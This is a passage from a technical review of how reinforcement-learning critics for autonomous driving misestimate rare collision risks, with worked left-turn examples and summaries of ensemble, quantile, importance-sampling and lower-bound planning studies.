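Turning is the better choice with a penalty of 50, but waiting is better with a penalty of 500. The estimate from a log without collisions is 10 in both cases, so a designer who raises the penalty to make the car more careful doesn't change its behaviour. Once the log contains a collision, a larger penalty makes the estimate depend more on luck. With a penalty of 5,000, each additional collision among the 100 turns lowers the estimate by about 50.

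The number of recorded collisions limits the accuracy of a collision risk estimate. Estimating the risk to within about 10% takes roughly 100 collisions, which means logging 10,000 turns if 1% of turns end in a collision.

When a critic learns from one record at a time, the effect of a collision on its estimates can also fade. Suppose its estimate for turning is 10 and each update closes a tenth of the gap to the target. A collision lowers the estimate to −41. Each completed turn then moves it back towards 10, and after 34 of them it is above 8.49 and the critic favours turning again. Collisions occur about once in 100 turns, so this will usually happen before the next one. Smaller updates would make the effect last longer, but learning would be slower.

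### Why ordinary training makes this worse

Training usually minimises the average error over all records. Suppose one kind of gap accounts for one record in 10,000, and the critic's estimate there is wrong by 50. This adds 50²/10,000 = 0.25 to the average squared error, the same as an error of 0.5 on every record. Correcting a potentially fatal error can therefore lower the average no more than a small improvement in ordinary driving does. Ordinary driving also makes up most of the data, and *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) describes its training data as dominated by less interesting behaviour, such as driving straight.

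Competent drivers add to the imbalance because they avoid the actions for which the critic most needs data. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) restricts the critic's estimates to a fixed range of possible values, which limits the overestimates that can result. In the left-turn example, a maximum of 10 would rule out the estimate of 14 for accelerating hard. It would not correct the estimate of 10 for turning, because that is within the range.

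Driving logs can also make a safe action look dangerous. Drivers brake hard mainly when something is already going wrong, so braking and collisions often occur together. Qu and colleagues point out that a risk classifier trained on such data can learn that braking raises the risk.

| Moment | Driver's action | Number of moments | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Brakes hard | 90 | 9 |
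| Dangerous | Does not brake hard | 10 | 4 |
| Ordinary | Brakes hard | 10 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Does not brake hard | 9,890 | 0 |

In dangerous moments, braking hard cuts the risk of a collision from 40% to 10%. But over the whole log, 9% of hard braking comes before a collision, compared with 0.04% of other actions, so hard braking looks more than 200 times as dangerous as not braking hard.

A critic avoids this mistake if its state distinguishes dangerous moments from ordinary ones and it has enough examples of both actions in each kind of moment. The state may lack the cue that made the driver brake, such as a child's movement between parked cars. Even if the state includes the cue, the log gives the critic only ten dangerous moments in which the driver did not brake hard. SAFER's training discourages its risk estimate from rising when the car brakes harder.

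### Measuring the error in rare states

The clearest measurements of how value error relates to rarity come from outside car driving. In *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) studied a simulated bus line with 22 stops, where a policy decides how long to hold a bus at each stop to keep buses from bunching together.

The researchers measured how rare a state was from the time gaps to the bus ahead and the bus behind. For each stop and direction, they fitted a normal distribution to the two gaps and calculated each state's distance from the distribution's centre, allowing for the spread of the gaps and the correlation between them. They then compared the critics' estimates with the discounted rewards that followed in recorded test runs.

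SAC's errors rose sharply as states became rarer, as did those of DSAC, a version of SAC that learns a distribution of returns. RE-SAC, which trains a group of critics, had the lowest error at every level of rarity. Its average error was 1,647, compared with 4,343 for SAC and 5,945 for DSAC.

These figures don't show how wrong the estimates would be in use. Before calculating the errors, the researchers rescaled each method's estimates to match the average and spread of the actual returns, which removes any general tendency to estimate too high or too low. For methods with several critics, they also used whichever critic came closest to the actual return in each state, which a planner could not know in advance. This can favour methods with more critics. The choice of critic made little difference in their tests on simulated robots, where using the average critic instead raised the error of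 one RE-SAC version from 23.3 to 25.0 and SAC's from 41.6 to 43.0. They did not report this comparison for the buses.

The reference values are also noisy because each is the return from a single run. Even a perfect critic would show some error, and more where passenger numbers and traffic made the outcome harder to predict, which may explain part of the rise in error. An unusual gap between buses is also not necessarily dangerous or absent from the training data.

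Another experiment in the same work shows that caution can also cause errors. When the training targets used the lowest of ten critics' estimates, the values were too low by 673 on average. When they used the average of the ten estimates, the values were too high by only 16, and the policy's results improved in all three training runs. This experiment did not use the rescaling, so it is stronger evidence about the bias itself, though only for one noisy bus simulation.

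#### Risks too small to represent

Some critics output a distribution of possible returns instead of an average. Many represent it with M equally likely values, called particles. Haußmann and Kandemir (2026), in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such a critic cannot correctly represent an event with a probability below 1/M, however it was trained. With 128 particles, the smallest nonzero risk it can represent is about 0.8%, so a risk of 0.3% would round to zero. Suppose a turn is worth 10 before collision risk is counted, and a collision carries a penalty of 5,000. A 0.3% collision risk lowers the turn's value to −5, but a critic that rounds the risk to zero still values it at 10.

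The researchers tested this on a short chain of decisions with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. With 128 particles, the critics' estimates of that probability were off by a factor of more than 100. The critics needed about 2,000 particles to locate the catastrophe. A proposed alternative, which learns a smooth distribution and draws samples from it, was off by a factor of about 1.2. But it fails when returns can take only a few exact values, such as the 10 and −500 of the left turn. Particles work better in those cases.

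### Simulating rare events more often

If a simulator can produce a rare event on demand, the critic doesn't have to wait for it. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, describe a method for this. They count an event as rare only if it also has a large effect on the value, because an infrequent event with no consequences does not matter to the estimate. The probability of the next state is

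p(s′|s, a) = (1 − ε) f(s′|s, a) + ε g(s′|s)

where ε is the probability of the rare event, f describes what normally follows, and g describes what follows the rare event. The action does not affect ε or g.

The simulator produces the rare event with a probability ε̂ that is higher than its true probability ε. The learning program corrects for this with importance sampling, multiplying each target by ε/ε̂ after a rare event and by (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) otherwise.

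Suppose the rare event is an oncoming car that is much faster than it looks, and we want the value of always turning at the unclear gap. The event's true probability is 1%, but the simulator produces it half the time. A collision then counts as −500 × 0.01/0.5 = −10, and a completed turn as 10 × 0.99/0.5 = 19.8. Their average is 4.9, the correct value. The standard deviation of a single result falls from 50.7 to 14.9, so we need about one-twelfth as many simulated turns for the same accuracy.

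The algorithm adjusts ε̂ as it learns, according to how much the rare event contributes to the value. In the left-turn example, ε̂ would settle at about 34%. Frank and colleagues first tested the algorithm on small random problems in which the rare event had a probability of 0.1%. It beat ordinary temporal-difference learning even though they gave the ordinary method 2,300 steps for each step of their own.

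They also estimated the value of a policy for running a telecommunications network between ten cities, where each link failed about once every four years. Their algorithm raised the failure rate to about once every 54 days. Its estimate settled quickly, while the ordinary method's estimate fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same value.

Driving fits the method's assumptions less well. The method needs the true probability of the rare event. If the designer assumes 1% when it is really 2%, the critic's estimate will include only half the expected penalty for collisions. Other drivers also react to the car, so its actions can change the probability. The designer must also identify the rare events in advance. Ciosek and Whiteson (2016) partly address this by learning which environment settings to simulate more often, but the simulator must still include those settings.

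Bootstrapping can also help with rare events. Suppose 10% of turns force the oncoming car to brake hard, and 10% of those end in a collision. A critic can learn the second probability from hard braking in many other manoeuvres and use it to estimate the value of the turn. Cheng and Weare (2024) prove in *The Surprising Efficiency Of Temporal Difference Learning For Rare Event Prediction* that, for problems with a finite number of states, a form of temporal-difference learning can estimate rare-event values far more efficiently than averaging complete returns. The advantage depends on good data about the intermediate states.

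### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that the rarity of safety-critical situations makes it hard to learn safe driving at all. Training adjusts a network's parameters along a gradient estimated by averaging over a batch of data. If only a tiny share of the data carries information about safety, the rest adds noise that can hide that information.

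They compare two estimates of the gradient from the same batch. One uses all the data, and the other sets the contribution of ordinary driving to zero. If ρ is the share of safety-critical data, then

variance with all data ≥ (1/ρ) × variance with safety-critical data only

If one record in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. This result assumes that contributions from ordinary driving average out to zero, and that contributions from ordinary and critical records have the same typical size. Liu and Feng expect the second assumption to be roughly true at the start of training.

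The first assumption is doubtful for a Q-function used to choose between turning and waiting. The critic learns the value of the safe alternative from records of uneventful waiting, so those records affect the decision. Leaving out ordinary driving also removes noise without adding critical events, so a batch of a million records with one near-collision would still have only one after filtering.

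Selecting the critical data is also difficult. In an earlier version of their paper, from 2022, Liu and Feng warn against using crashes alone and recommend including near misses. If a critic learned about turning only from the collisions in the left-turn example, it would value every turn at −500 and the car would never turn.

The paper's most persuasive point is that a car produces fewer dangerous events to learn from as it becomes safer, so each further improvement is harder. This argument doesn't depend on the theorem. The paper estimates that human drivers average about 100 million miles between fatal crashes.

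### Would more data or heavier weights solve it?

More data would correct the left-turn estimate if the new records included collisions, but adding ordinary driving is a slow way to get such records. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that the benefit of more data differed considerably between lane keeping, lane changing and turning, and recommends targeted collection. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier finding that adding rare scenarios was more effective than adding randomly chosen ones.

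Useful rare scenes are hard to find in existing data. Hallgarten and colleagues searched a nuPlan test set for scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60%. Of the 51 they found, 28 came from faults in the simulation or unrealistic behaviour by other vehicles, and 13 were basic planning failures in undemanding scenes. Only ten involved collisions with pedestrians or during merges, and even those partly reflected the simulator's limitations. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) notes that altering recorded traffic to create danger often produces scenes that are unrealistically aggressive or not dangerous at all.

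SAFER instead creates failures in a simulator. Partly trained drivers make their own mistakes, and scripted events make a good driver brake unnecessarily or too late. An expert policy labels every state with the action it would have taken, so the data include both the consequences of a mistake and how to avoid them. This addresses the shortage of failures, but only in simulated traffic.

Giving rare records more weight cannot add an outcome that the log lacks, such as a collision. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) makes the same point about actions that are absent from the data. If the log has one collision in 100 turns and we count it ten times, the collision risk in the weighted data is 9.2%, and the critic's value for turning drops from 4.9 to −36.8. Correcting for the extra weight, as Frank and colleagues do, brings the estimate back to 4.9. They can learn more because their simulator produces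 new collisions, whereas a weighted log repeats the same one.

Giving rare cases more weight in training can still increase their influence on a network, but the effect may not last. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting changes a deep classifier's predictions early in training, but that this effect fades if the network can classify all its training examples correctly. Some common training techniques partly restored the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same pattern in image classification. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, provide a theoretical explanation.

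These results apply most directly to networks that classify situations as safe or dangerous, such as SAFER's risk estimate, which is trained with recorded safety events at 20 times the normal weight. A critic is different because the same state and action can lead to either 10 or −500. It cannot match both outcomes, so the weights continue to affect its estimate. But no two recorded gaps are exactly alike, so a large enough network could memorise the collision at one gap and still value a turn at 10 in all the similar ones.

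## Measuring how far an estimate can be trusted

To know when to rely on a critic's estimate, the planner needs a second number that measures how uncertain the estimate is.

More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or imperfect fitting, but it cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the randomness of traffic. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) treats epistemic uncertainty as a property of the learner, so two critics can have different amounts of it in the same situation.

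The law of total variance separates the two exactly. Let Z be the return of an action, and let M be one of the possible descriptions of traffic that fit the data. Then

Var(Z) = E_M[Var(Z | M)] + Var_M(E[Z | M])

The first term on the right, the aleatoric part, measures how much the return would still vary if we knew which description was correct. The last term, the epistemic part, measures how much the expected return differs between descriptions. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) bases its planner for junctions without signals on this equation.

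Suppose a car is waiting to turn left and could creep forward. In one case, thousands of recorded turns show that half of oncoming drivers yield in this situation. Creeping forward returns 9 if the driver yields and 1 otherwise. In the other case, the oncoming vehicle is of a kind that never appeared in training. Five equally plausible descriptions of how it behaves put the expected return of creeping forward at 9, 2, 6, 1 and 7, and under each one the return varies by only 0.5 either way.

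| Oncoming vehicle | Expected return | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car that may yield | 5 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Vehicle of an unknown kind | 5 | 0.25 | 9.2 | 9.45 |

With the ordinary car, the estimate of 5 is correct and the self-driving car can act on it. More training would not help, but watching the driver for another second might, so the self-driving car should choose an action that lets it stop. With the unknown vehicle, the estimate is unreliable. The self-driving car should choose an action with well-known consequences, such as staying behind the line, and engineers should add the scene to the training data. An alarm based on total variance would go off first for the ordinary car, where the estimate is correct.

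The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the critic's inputs. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) points out that if a model cannot identify a quantity from its inputs, the quantity looks like noise to that model, even if another model could learn it. For example, if the state leaves out turn signals, some predictable turns will look random.

### Ensembles and fixed random priors

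An ensemble is a group of critics that estimate the same Q-function. Resampling gives each critic a different selection of the data, and the spread of their estimates serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. With K critics whose average estimate is Q̄, the spread is the square root of

σ² = (1/K) Σ (Q_k − Q̄)²

A log contains 100 turns at the unclear gap, one of which ended in a collision. Each of five critics trains on about half the records. Critics trained on the collision record estimate the value of turning at about −0.2, and the others estimate it at 10. If two of the five train on that record, the estimates are 10, 10, 10, −0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 5.0. This large spread correctly indicates that the estimate depends on a single record.

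Resampling does little to separate critics in situations with no data, because similar networks may extrapolate in similar ways. A randomised prior function adds variety there. Each critic becomes the sum of two networks,

Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + βp_k(s, a)

where training adjusts f_k but never changes p_k, a network with random parameters. The factor β sets the size of the random part. Where data exist, f_k learns to cancel the prior, so the sums agree. Elsewhere nothing teaches f_k to cancel it. The example uses β = 1 and a familiar gap where turning is worth 4.9.

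| Critic | Prior, familiar gap | Learned part | Sum | Prior, unknown vehicle | Learned part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.9 | 4.9 | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | −4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | −2 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The spread is 0 at the familiar gap and 3.0 for the unknown vehicle. Tripling β would triple the second figure, so the spread can indicate that a situation is unfamiliar but doesn't measure the estimate's error in points. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that nobody had explicitly shown that the spread of such ensembles shrinks as data accumulate.

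### Counting similar cases

A planner can also count how often the training data contain a similar state and action. The standard error of an average over n records shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which suggests the measure

u = c/√n

where c is a typical spread of single returns. For turns at the unclear gap, c is about 50, so 100 records give u = 5 and 10,000 give 0.5. If the designer fixes c in advance, the measure stays at 5 even when none of the 100 turns ended in a collision. Five critics trained on that log would all estimate 10, with no spread from resampling.

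No two traffic scenes are identical, so the designer must decide which ones count as similar. Broad groups hide unusual scenes, while narrow ones leave almost every group empty. A common approach instead of grouping scenes is to measure their distance from the training data, but *RE-SAC*, the bus study, cautions that this distance is not the same as epistemic uncertainty. A scene's value can be easy to estimate even when the scene is far from the average, and a scene can look familiar when its consequences have changed, as on a road with invisible ice.

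### Critics that predict a distribution

A critic can measure aleatoric uncertainty by predicting quantiles of the return. The quantile at τ = 0.1 is the value that the return falls below 10% of the time. Training weights the absolute error by 0.9 for overestimates and 0.1 for underestimates, so the average weighted error is smallest when 10% of the returns lie below the prediction. Repeating this for many values of τ approximates the whole distribution. Rezaee and colleagues used the lowest predicted quantile as the action's value, both in the training targets and when choosing an action.

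An ensemble of quantile critics measures both kinds of uncertainty. Let Z_k,τ be critic k's prediction for quantile τ. The two variances are

aleatoric: Var_τ(E_k[Z_k,τ])

epistemic: Var_k(E_τ[Z_k,τ])

The aleatoric formula averages each quantile over the critics and then measures the spread across quantiles. The epistemic formula averages each critic's quantiles and then measures the spread across critics. With two quantiles per critic, all five critics would predict (1, 9) for the ordinary car, giving an aleatoric variance of 16 and an epistemic variance of 0. For the unknown vehicle, they would predict (8.5, 9.5), (1.5, 2.5), (5.5, 6.5), (0.5, 1.5) and (6.5, 7.5). The aleatoric variance is then 0.25 and the epistemic variance 9.2, as in the table of left turns.

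This pair of formulas can miss disagreement between critics. Suppose one critic predicts returns of 1 and 9, and another predicts 5 and 5. They disagree about whether the action is risky, but both averages are 5, so the epistemic variance is 0. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) instead measures the disagreement at each quantile and averages the results, which gives 4.

### Early tests on a motorway and at junctions

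*Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) tested ensembles with fixed priors on a simulated one-way motorway. The planner drove a 16-metre truck among 25 cars on three lanes. Every second, it chose among ten combinations of acceleration and lane change. It used ten critics with β = 50, and each new transition entered each critic's training data with probability 0.5.

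The researchers measured uncertainty by the coefficient of variation, c_v, which is the spread of the critics' estimates divided by their average. Late in training, c_v for the chosen actions settled at about 0.01, so they classified an action as safe if c_v was below 0.02. The planner took the safe action with the highest average Q-value. If no action was safe, the vehicle stayed in its lane and braked at 4 m/s².

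After five million training steps, they put the truck in situations it had never met:

- With oncoming vehicles, c_v was consistently above 0.2, ten times the limit.
- With a stopped vehicle ahead and the next lane blocked, the average Q-values favoured keeping speed, which would have caused a crash. But c_v exceeded the limit as soon as the vehicle came within the 200-metre sensor range, and the truck braked in time. A standard Q-learning planner braked too late.
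- With a car approaching from behind at 55 m/s in the next lane, c_v was above 0.025 for changing lanes and about 0.015 for braking gently. The truck waited and changed lanes after the car had passed.

The choice of limit matters, because in the speeding car example a limit of 0.03 could have allowed the lane change. The demonstrations were also selected ones. The rule was switched off in the ordinary test drives, so the results do not show how often it would have braked needlessly.

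The coefficient of variation becomes very large when the average value is close to zero, and adding the same constant to every return changes it without changing which action is best. A limit on it that was set for one task therefore cannot be carried over to another.

Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, needed a limit of 0.2 on c_v at simulated junctions, where 99% of chosen actions in ordinary tests had a c_v below 0.15. The rule removed the few collisions that remained in 100 ordinary test drives. In one of these collisions, c_v had risen well before the crash, while the car was failing to brake. The researchers attribute this to rare states seldom updating the critics, so that the learned parts never fully cancel the priors. With faster traffic than in training, the rule prevented most but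 not all collisions, and the car used its fallback action more often.

#### Ensemble quantile networks

In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) combined ten critics, fixed priors and quantiles in a planner called EQN. A truck had to cross a junction with dense traffic and a blocked view. The planner set separate limits on the aleatoric and epistemic spread. If either exceeded its limit, the truck stopped before the junction, or followed the learned policy if it was too late to stop. The table shows averages over five training runs, each tested on 1,000 drives.

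| Aleatoric limit | Epistemic limit | Collisions (%) | Crossing time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.9 | 32.0 |
| 3.0 | None | 0.6 | 33.8 |
| 2.0 | None | 0.5 | 38.4 |
| 1.5 | None | 0.3 | 47.2 |
| 1.0 | None | 0.0 | 71.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

The strictest aleatoric limit removed the last collisions but more than doubled the crossing time. Adding an epistemic limit to the moderate aleatoric limit also removed them, while adding only 1.7 seconds to the crossing time. This result is useful, but it is based on about three collisions per 1,000 drives. The other cars in this simulation ignored the truck, which made collisions more likely than in real traffic.

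One near-collision in a related test, which used a single quantile critic, resembles the case of the driver who may or may not yield. An approaching car had slowed behind another car that turned off. The critic's predicted returns for the truck crossing immediately were mostly positive, because the approaching car would probably turn too, but they included a small chance of a collision. The variance of these returns was 12.0, so any variance limit below that would have made the truck wait.

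To test epistemic uncertainty, the researchers raised the top speed of crossing traffic from 15 m/s, the maximum in training, to 25 m/s. Collisions increased when there was no limit on epistemic uncertainty. A strict limit prevented the increase, but more drives ran out of time. Detecting the faster traffic required a large enough β and enough critics, neither of which made much difference in ordinary traffic. A designer who tests only in ordinary traffic could therefore choose too small a β without noticing.

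The aleatoric measure can also miss small risks, for the same reason that a critic with too few particles does. Its lowest quantile is at about 3%, so it can overlook the 1% risk of a collision at the unclear gap.

### Asking an expert when uncertain

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that requests expert advice when uncertainty is high during training. The planner learns to cross junctions without signals in the CARLA simulator, using a camera and a laser scanner. The expert is CARLA's rule-based traffic controller, which has access to the exact position of every vehicle.

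Each of the planner's critics predicts quantiles of the return. To measure epistemic uncertainty, the planner averages each critic's worst predicted returns (the conditional value at risk), computes the variance of these averages across critics, and then averages that variance over all actions. To measure aleatoric uncertainty, it computes the variance of the low quantiles for the chosen action. The planner requests advice when either measure exceeds a set percentile of that measure's recent values, so the thresholds change during training.

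Advice lasts for several steps, and then the planner must drive alone for several more. The advice budget is the share of training during which the planner may ask for advice. The table shows the percentage of successful crossings at two traffic densities. A density of 1.0 is the most traffic the test allows. Each figure covers three training runs.

| Training | Budget (%) | Success at density 0.75 (%) | Success at density 1.0 (%) |
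|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 67.0 | 55.3 |
| One step of advice, one alone | 50 | 67.3 | 52.7 |
| Five steps of advice, five alone | 25 | 69.4 | 57.7 |
| Five steps of advice, five alone | 50 | 73.5 | 60.7 |
| Five steps of advice, five alone | 75 | 64.2 | 47.1 |
| Five and five, with a guard while driving | 50 | 76.1 | 67.2 |

Advice covering a single step did not help, and too much advice did harm. The gain therefore depended on showing the planner whole manoeuvres and then having it drive without advice. The comparison did not include a planner that requested advice at random moments, so it is unclear how much the uncertainty measures contributed.

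The guard in the last row works without the expert. It stops the car whenever aleatoric uncertainty exceeds the 90th percentile of values from a separate set of drives. In the densest traffic, it raised the success rate by 6.5 percentage points. At density 0.75 the gain was 2.6 points, less than the variation between runs. Even with the guard, between a quarter and a third of the crossings failed. Failures include collisions, leaving the road and running out of time. The results do not separate them, so the guard may have prevented crashes, but the table cannot show how many.

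### When critics agree on the same error

It is tempting to conclude that an estimate is right because the critics agree. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles* (2020) gives the relevant arithmetic. Averaging k critics divides the expected squared error by k if their errors are independent, and does not reduce it at all if the errors are perfectly correlated. The same assumptions also determine the spread. If each critic's error has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, then

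expected squared error of the average = σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

expected squared spread = σ²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k

For five critics whose individual errors have a standard deviation of 5, taking square roots gives:

| Correlation of errors | Typical error of the average | Typical spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 0 |

As the critics' errors become more alike, their average estimate becomes less accurate and their estimates agree more. Driving critics can share errors for many reasons. They are trained on the same log, so none of them learns from a collision that the log lacks. They use the same reward, so if the collision penalty is too small, every critic will overrate risky turns. They also receive the same perception output and usually have the same architecture.

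Training can also remove disagreement between critics. Suppose five critics value the clear gap at 4, 14, 9, 6 and 12. If each computes its own target, their values for waiting become 3, 13, 8, 5 and 11, and the uncertainty about the clear gap carries back to the earlier decision. If all five train on the average target, each learns a value of 8 and the disagreement disappears. Li, Yu and colleagues use such an average target, so the differences between their critics have to come from resampling and fixed priors.

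In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) studied targets that are shared by all critics and subtract the spread to keep estimates low. They proved that such targets can instead raise an estimate, which happened in 221 of 1,000 randomly generated toy problems. On difficult maze tasks, critics with shared targets failed completely, while critics with separate networks and targets did well. Ensembles that save computation by having the critics share most of one network were unreliable on those mazes. The same concern applies to the critics in the expert-advice study, because they share their encoder, the part of the network that processes the sensor data.

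There is good evidence that disagreement identifies difficult situations. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) estimated uncertainty by running one network five times, each time with a random part switched off, and adding the spread of the five values to a measure of disagreement about the best action. In simulated traffic, the most uncertain tenth of the vehicles crashed, left the road or failed to finish 14.8 times as often as the least uncertain tenth.

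Disagreement is a less reliable sign of error away from the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested five networks that predict how a scene will change. It measured the rank correlation between disagreement and error, which is 1 if both put all cases in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.678 near the training data and 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, on more random behaviour.

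Khan and Šiljak found a case where disagreement between networks fell as their predictions got worse. Three networks predicted how a block would move when a simulated robot pushed it. On a slippery floor, the prediction error rose to 2.79 times its usual size, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of ordinary runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's motion, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its usual level.

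The cause was that the networks made almost no use of the block's past motion, the only visible sign of a slippery floor. Replacing their recent images with copies of the current one barely changed their predictions. A more varied ensemble would not solve this, because information that none of the critics uses cannot make their predictions differ. Comparing each prediction with what happened revealed the change, but only after the fact.

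This experiment used a robot task and three lightly trained networks rather than driving critics, but it suggests a limit to the results of Hoel and colleagues. Their unfamiliar situations all involved speeds or directions that were visible in the state. A drop in the share of drivers who yield may not be visible there, so every critic could keep the same outdated value for turning.

### What a threshold costs

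If an alarm goes off whenever uncertainty exceeds a set limit, most alarms will be false when serious errors are rare. Suppose one decision in 10,000 rests on a badly wrong estimate, and the alarm catches 90% of these but also goes off in 1% of the other decisions. In a million decisions, it goes off for 90 bad estimates and about 10,000 acceptable ones, so fewer than 1% of alarms are justified.

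At five decisions a second, that is about 180 alarms an hour. Many would come in successive frames of the same scene, so the car would stop less often than that. A limit at the 90th percentile, like the one the guard uses in the expert-advice study, would raise about 1,800 alarms an hour in traffic similar to the drives used to set it.

A false alarm can be dangerous if it makes the car stop halfway across a junction, in the path of oncoming traffic. Stopping behind the line only delays the car by a few seconds. The truck in *Ensemble Quantile Networks* therefore stops only if it can do so before the junction. If the alarm comes later, the truck keeps following the policy whose estimate is in doubt.

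Li, Yu and colleagues criticise fixed limits because they depend on the scenario and a designer must set them by hand. Their planner instead adjusts its safety constraints gradually as the measured uncertainty changes, which avoids an abrupt switch at an arbitrary value. However, it measures uncertainty by the same spread between critics, so it cannot respond to an error that all the critics share.

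## Choosing by a lower bound and falling back on a baseline

A planner can choose the action with the highest lower bound on expected return, rather than the highest estimate. Each action's expected return exceeds its lower bound with a stated probability, such as 95%. An action with little data behind it then needs a much higher estimate than a familiar one before the car will choose it.

Consider again a log of 100 turns at the unclear gap, none of which ended in a collision. If each turn has a collision probability p, the chance of such a log is (1 − p)^100. That chance falls to 5% at p = 2.95%, which is the 95% upper limit on the risk. A collision replaces a reward of 10 with −500, so turning is worth 10 − 510p, and its lower bound is

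10 − 510 × 0.0295 = −5.0

The car therefore waits, whereas with the critic's estimate of 10 it would turn.

For a fair comparison, waiting needs a lower bound too. Suppose the log also contains 10,000 turns at the clear gap, ten of which ended in a collision. The upper limit on the collision risk is then 0.17%, which gives waiting a lower bound of 8.1, slightly below its true value of 8.49.

| Turns at the unclear gap, all without a collision | Upper limit on the risk (%) | Lower bound for turning |
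|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95 | −5.0 |
| 300 | 0.99 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 8.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.10 | 9.5 |

The car chooses turning over waiting once the log has about 820 clean turns, or about 1,010 if we use the true value of waiting. If the true risk is 1% per turn, the chance of 820 clean turns in a row is about 1 in 3,800, so the car would very rarely switch to turning because of a lucky run.

The result depends on how the planner calculates the bound. *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* mentions earlier work that relied on the central limit theorem. Such a bound is usually the average return minus 1.645 standard errors. All 100 clean turns had a return of 10, so the standard error is zero, the bound is 10, and the car turns.

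A lower bound on the expected return also differs from conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, which Li, Yu and colleagues use to rate actions. For turning at the unclear gap, the worst 5% of outcomes average −92. More logged data will not change that average, but it will raise the lower bound towards 4.9.

### The dynamically conservative planner

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases*, apply this principle to trajectories. Their planner, DCP, comes from Tsinghua University and works as follows:

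1. A formula generates nine curves with different sideways offsets and final speeds. Braking to a stop is the tenth candidate.
2. Resampling turns the training data into n data sets. A separate network learns from each set how the nearest four road users move.
3. For every combination of a candidate and a network, the planner simulates several drives and averages their returns.
4. The lowest of a candidate's n averages serves as its lower bound. The car follows the candidate with the highest lower bound and chooses again a tenth of a second later.

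In symbols, the choice is

arg max_π min_k Q_k(s, π)

where π is a candidate and k is one of the networks. DCP calculates these values by forward planning, adding up discounted rewards over a fixed horizon. The same rule would work with an ensemble of critics.

The networks make similar predictions when they have plenty of data, so the lowest average is close to the others and DCP drives much like an ordinary planner. With little data, one of the networks is more likely to predict that another vehicle will move into the car's path. Since a collision carries a penalty of 500, every candidate that crosses the other vehicle's predicted path gets a very low bound.

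The researchers tested DCP on an unprotected left turn in the CARLA simulator. They created 300 cases by varying the positions, speeds and intentions of the other vehicles. The planner had many training drives for some cases, few for others and none for the rest. Each planner then drove every case 50 times.

The efficient planner in the table is DCP with a single network, so it chooses the candidate with the highest expected return. The conservative planner avoids every place another vehicle could physically reach.

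| Planner | Runs without a collision (%) | Runs without a collision, rare cases (%) | Speed, rare cases (m/s) | Speed, typical cases (m/s) | Speed, all cases (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 96.57 | 93.97 | 4.562 | 5.247 | 4.953 |
| Conservative | 100 | 100 | 0.798 | 2.849 | 1.019 |
| DCP | 100 | 100 | 1.571 | 4.947 | 3.951 |

The efficient planner collided in about 515 of its 15,000 runs, all in rare cases, while DCP had no collisions. DCP drove 6% slower than the efficient planner in typical cases and 66% slower in rare ones. In one case with 218 training drives, DCP chose the same action as the efficient planner. In another with 17 training drives, it braked, while the efficient planner tried to pass an obstacle and hit it.

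The researchers divided the cases into rare and typical by their estimated lower bounds, but the speeds in the table do not fit a single division. The efficient planner's average speeds imply that 43% of cases were rare, while DCP's imply 30%. The two planners' speeds in rare cases may therefore come from different sets of cases.

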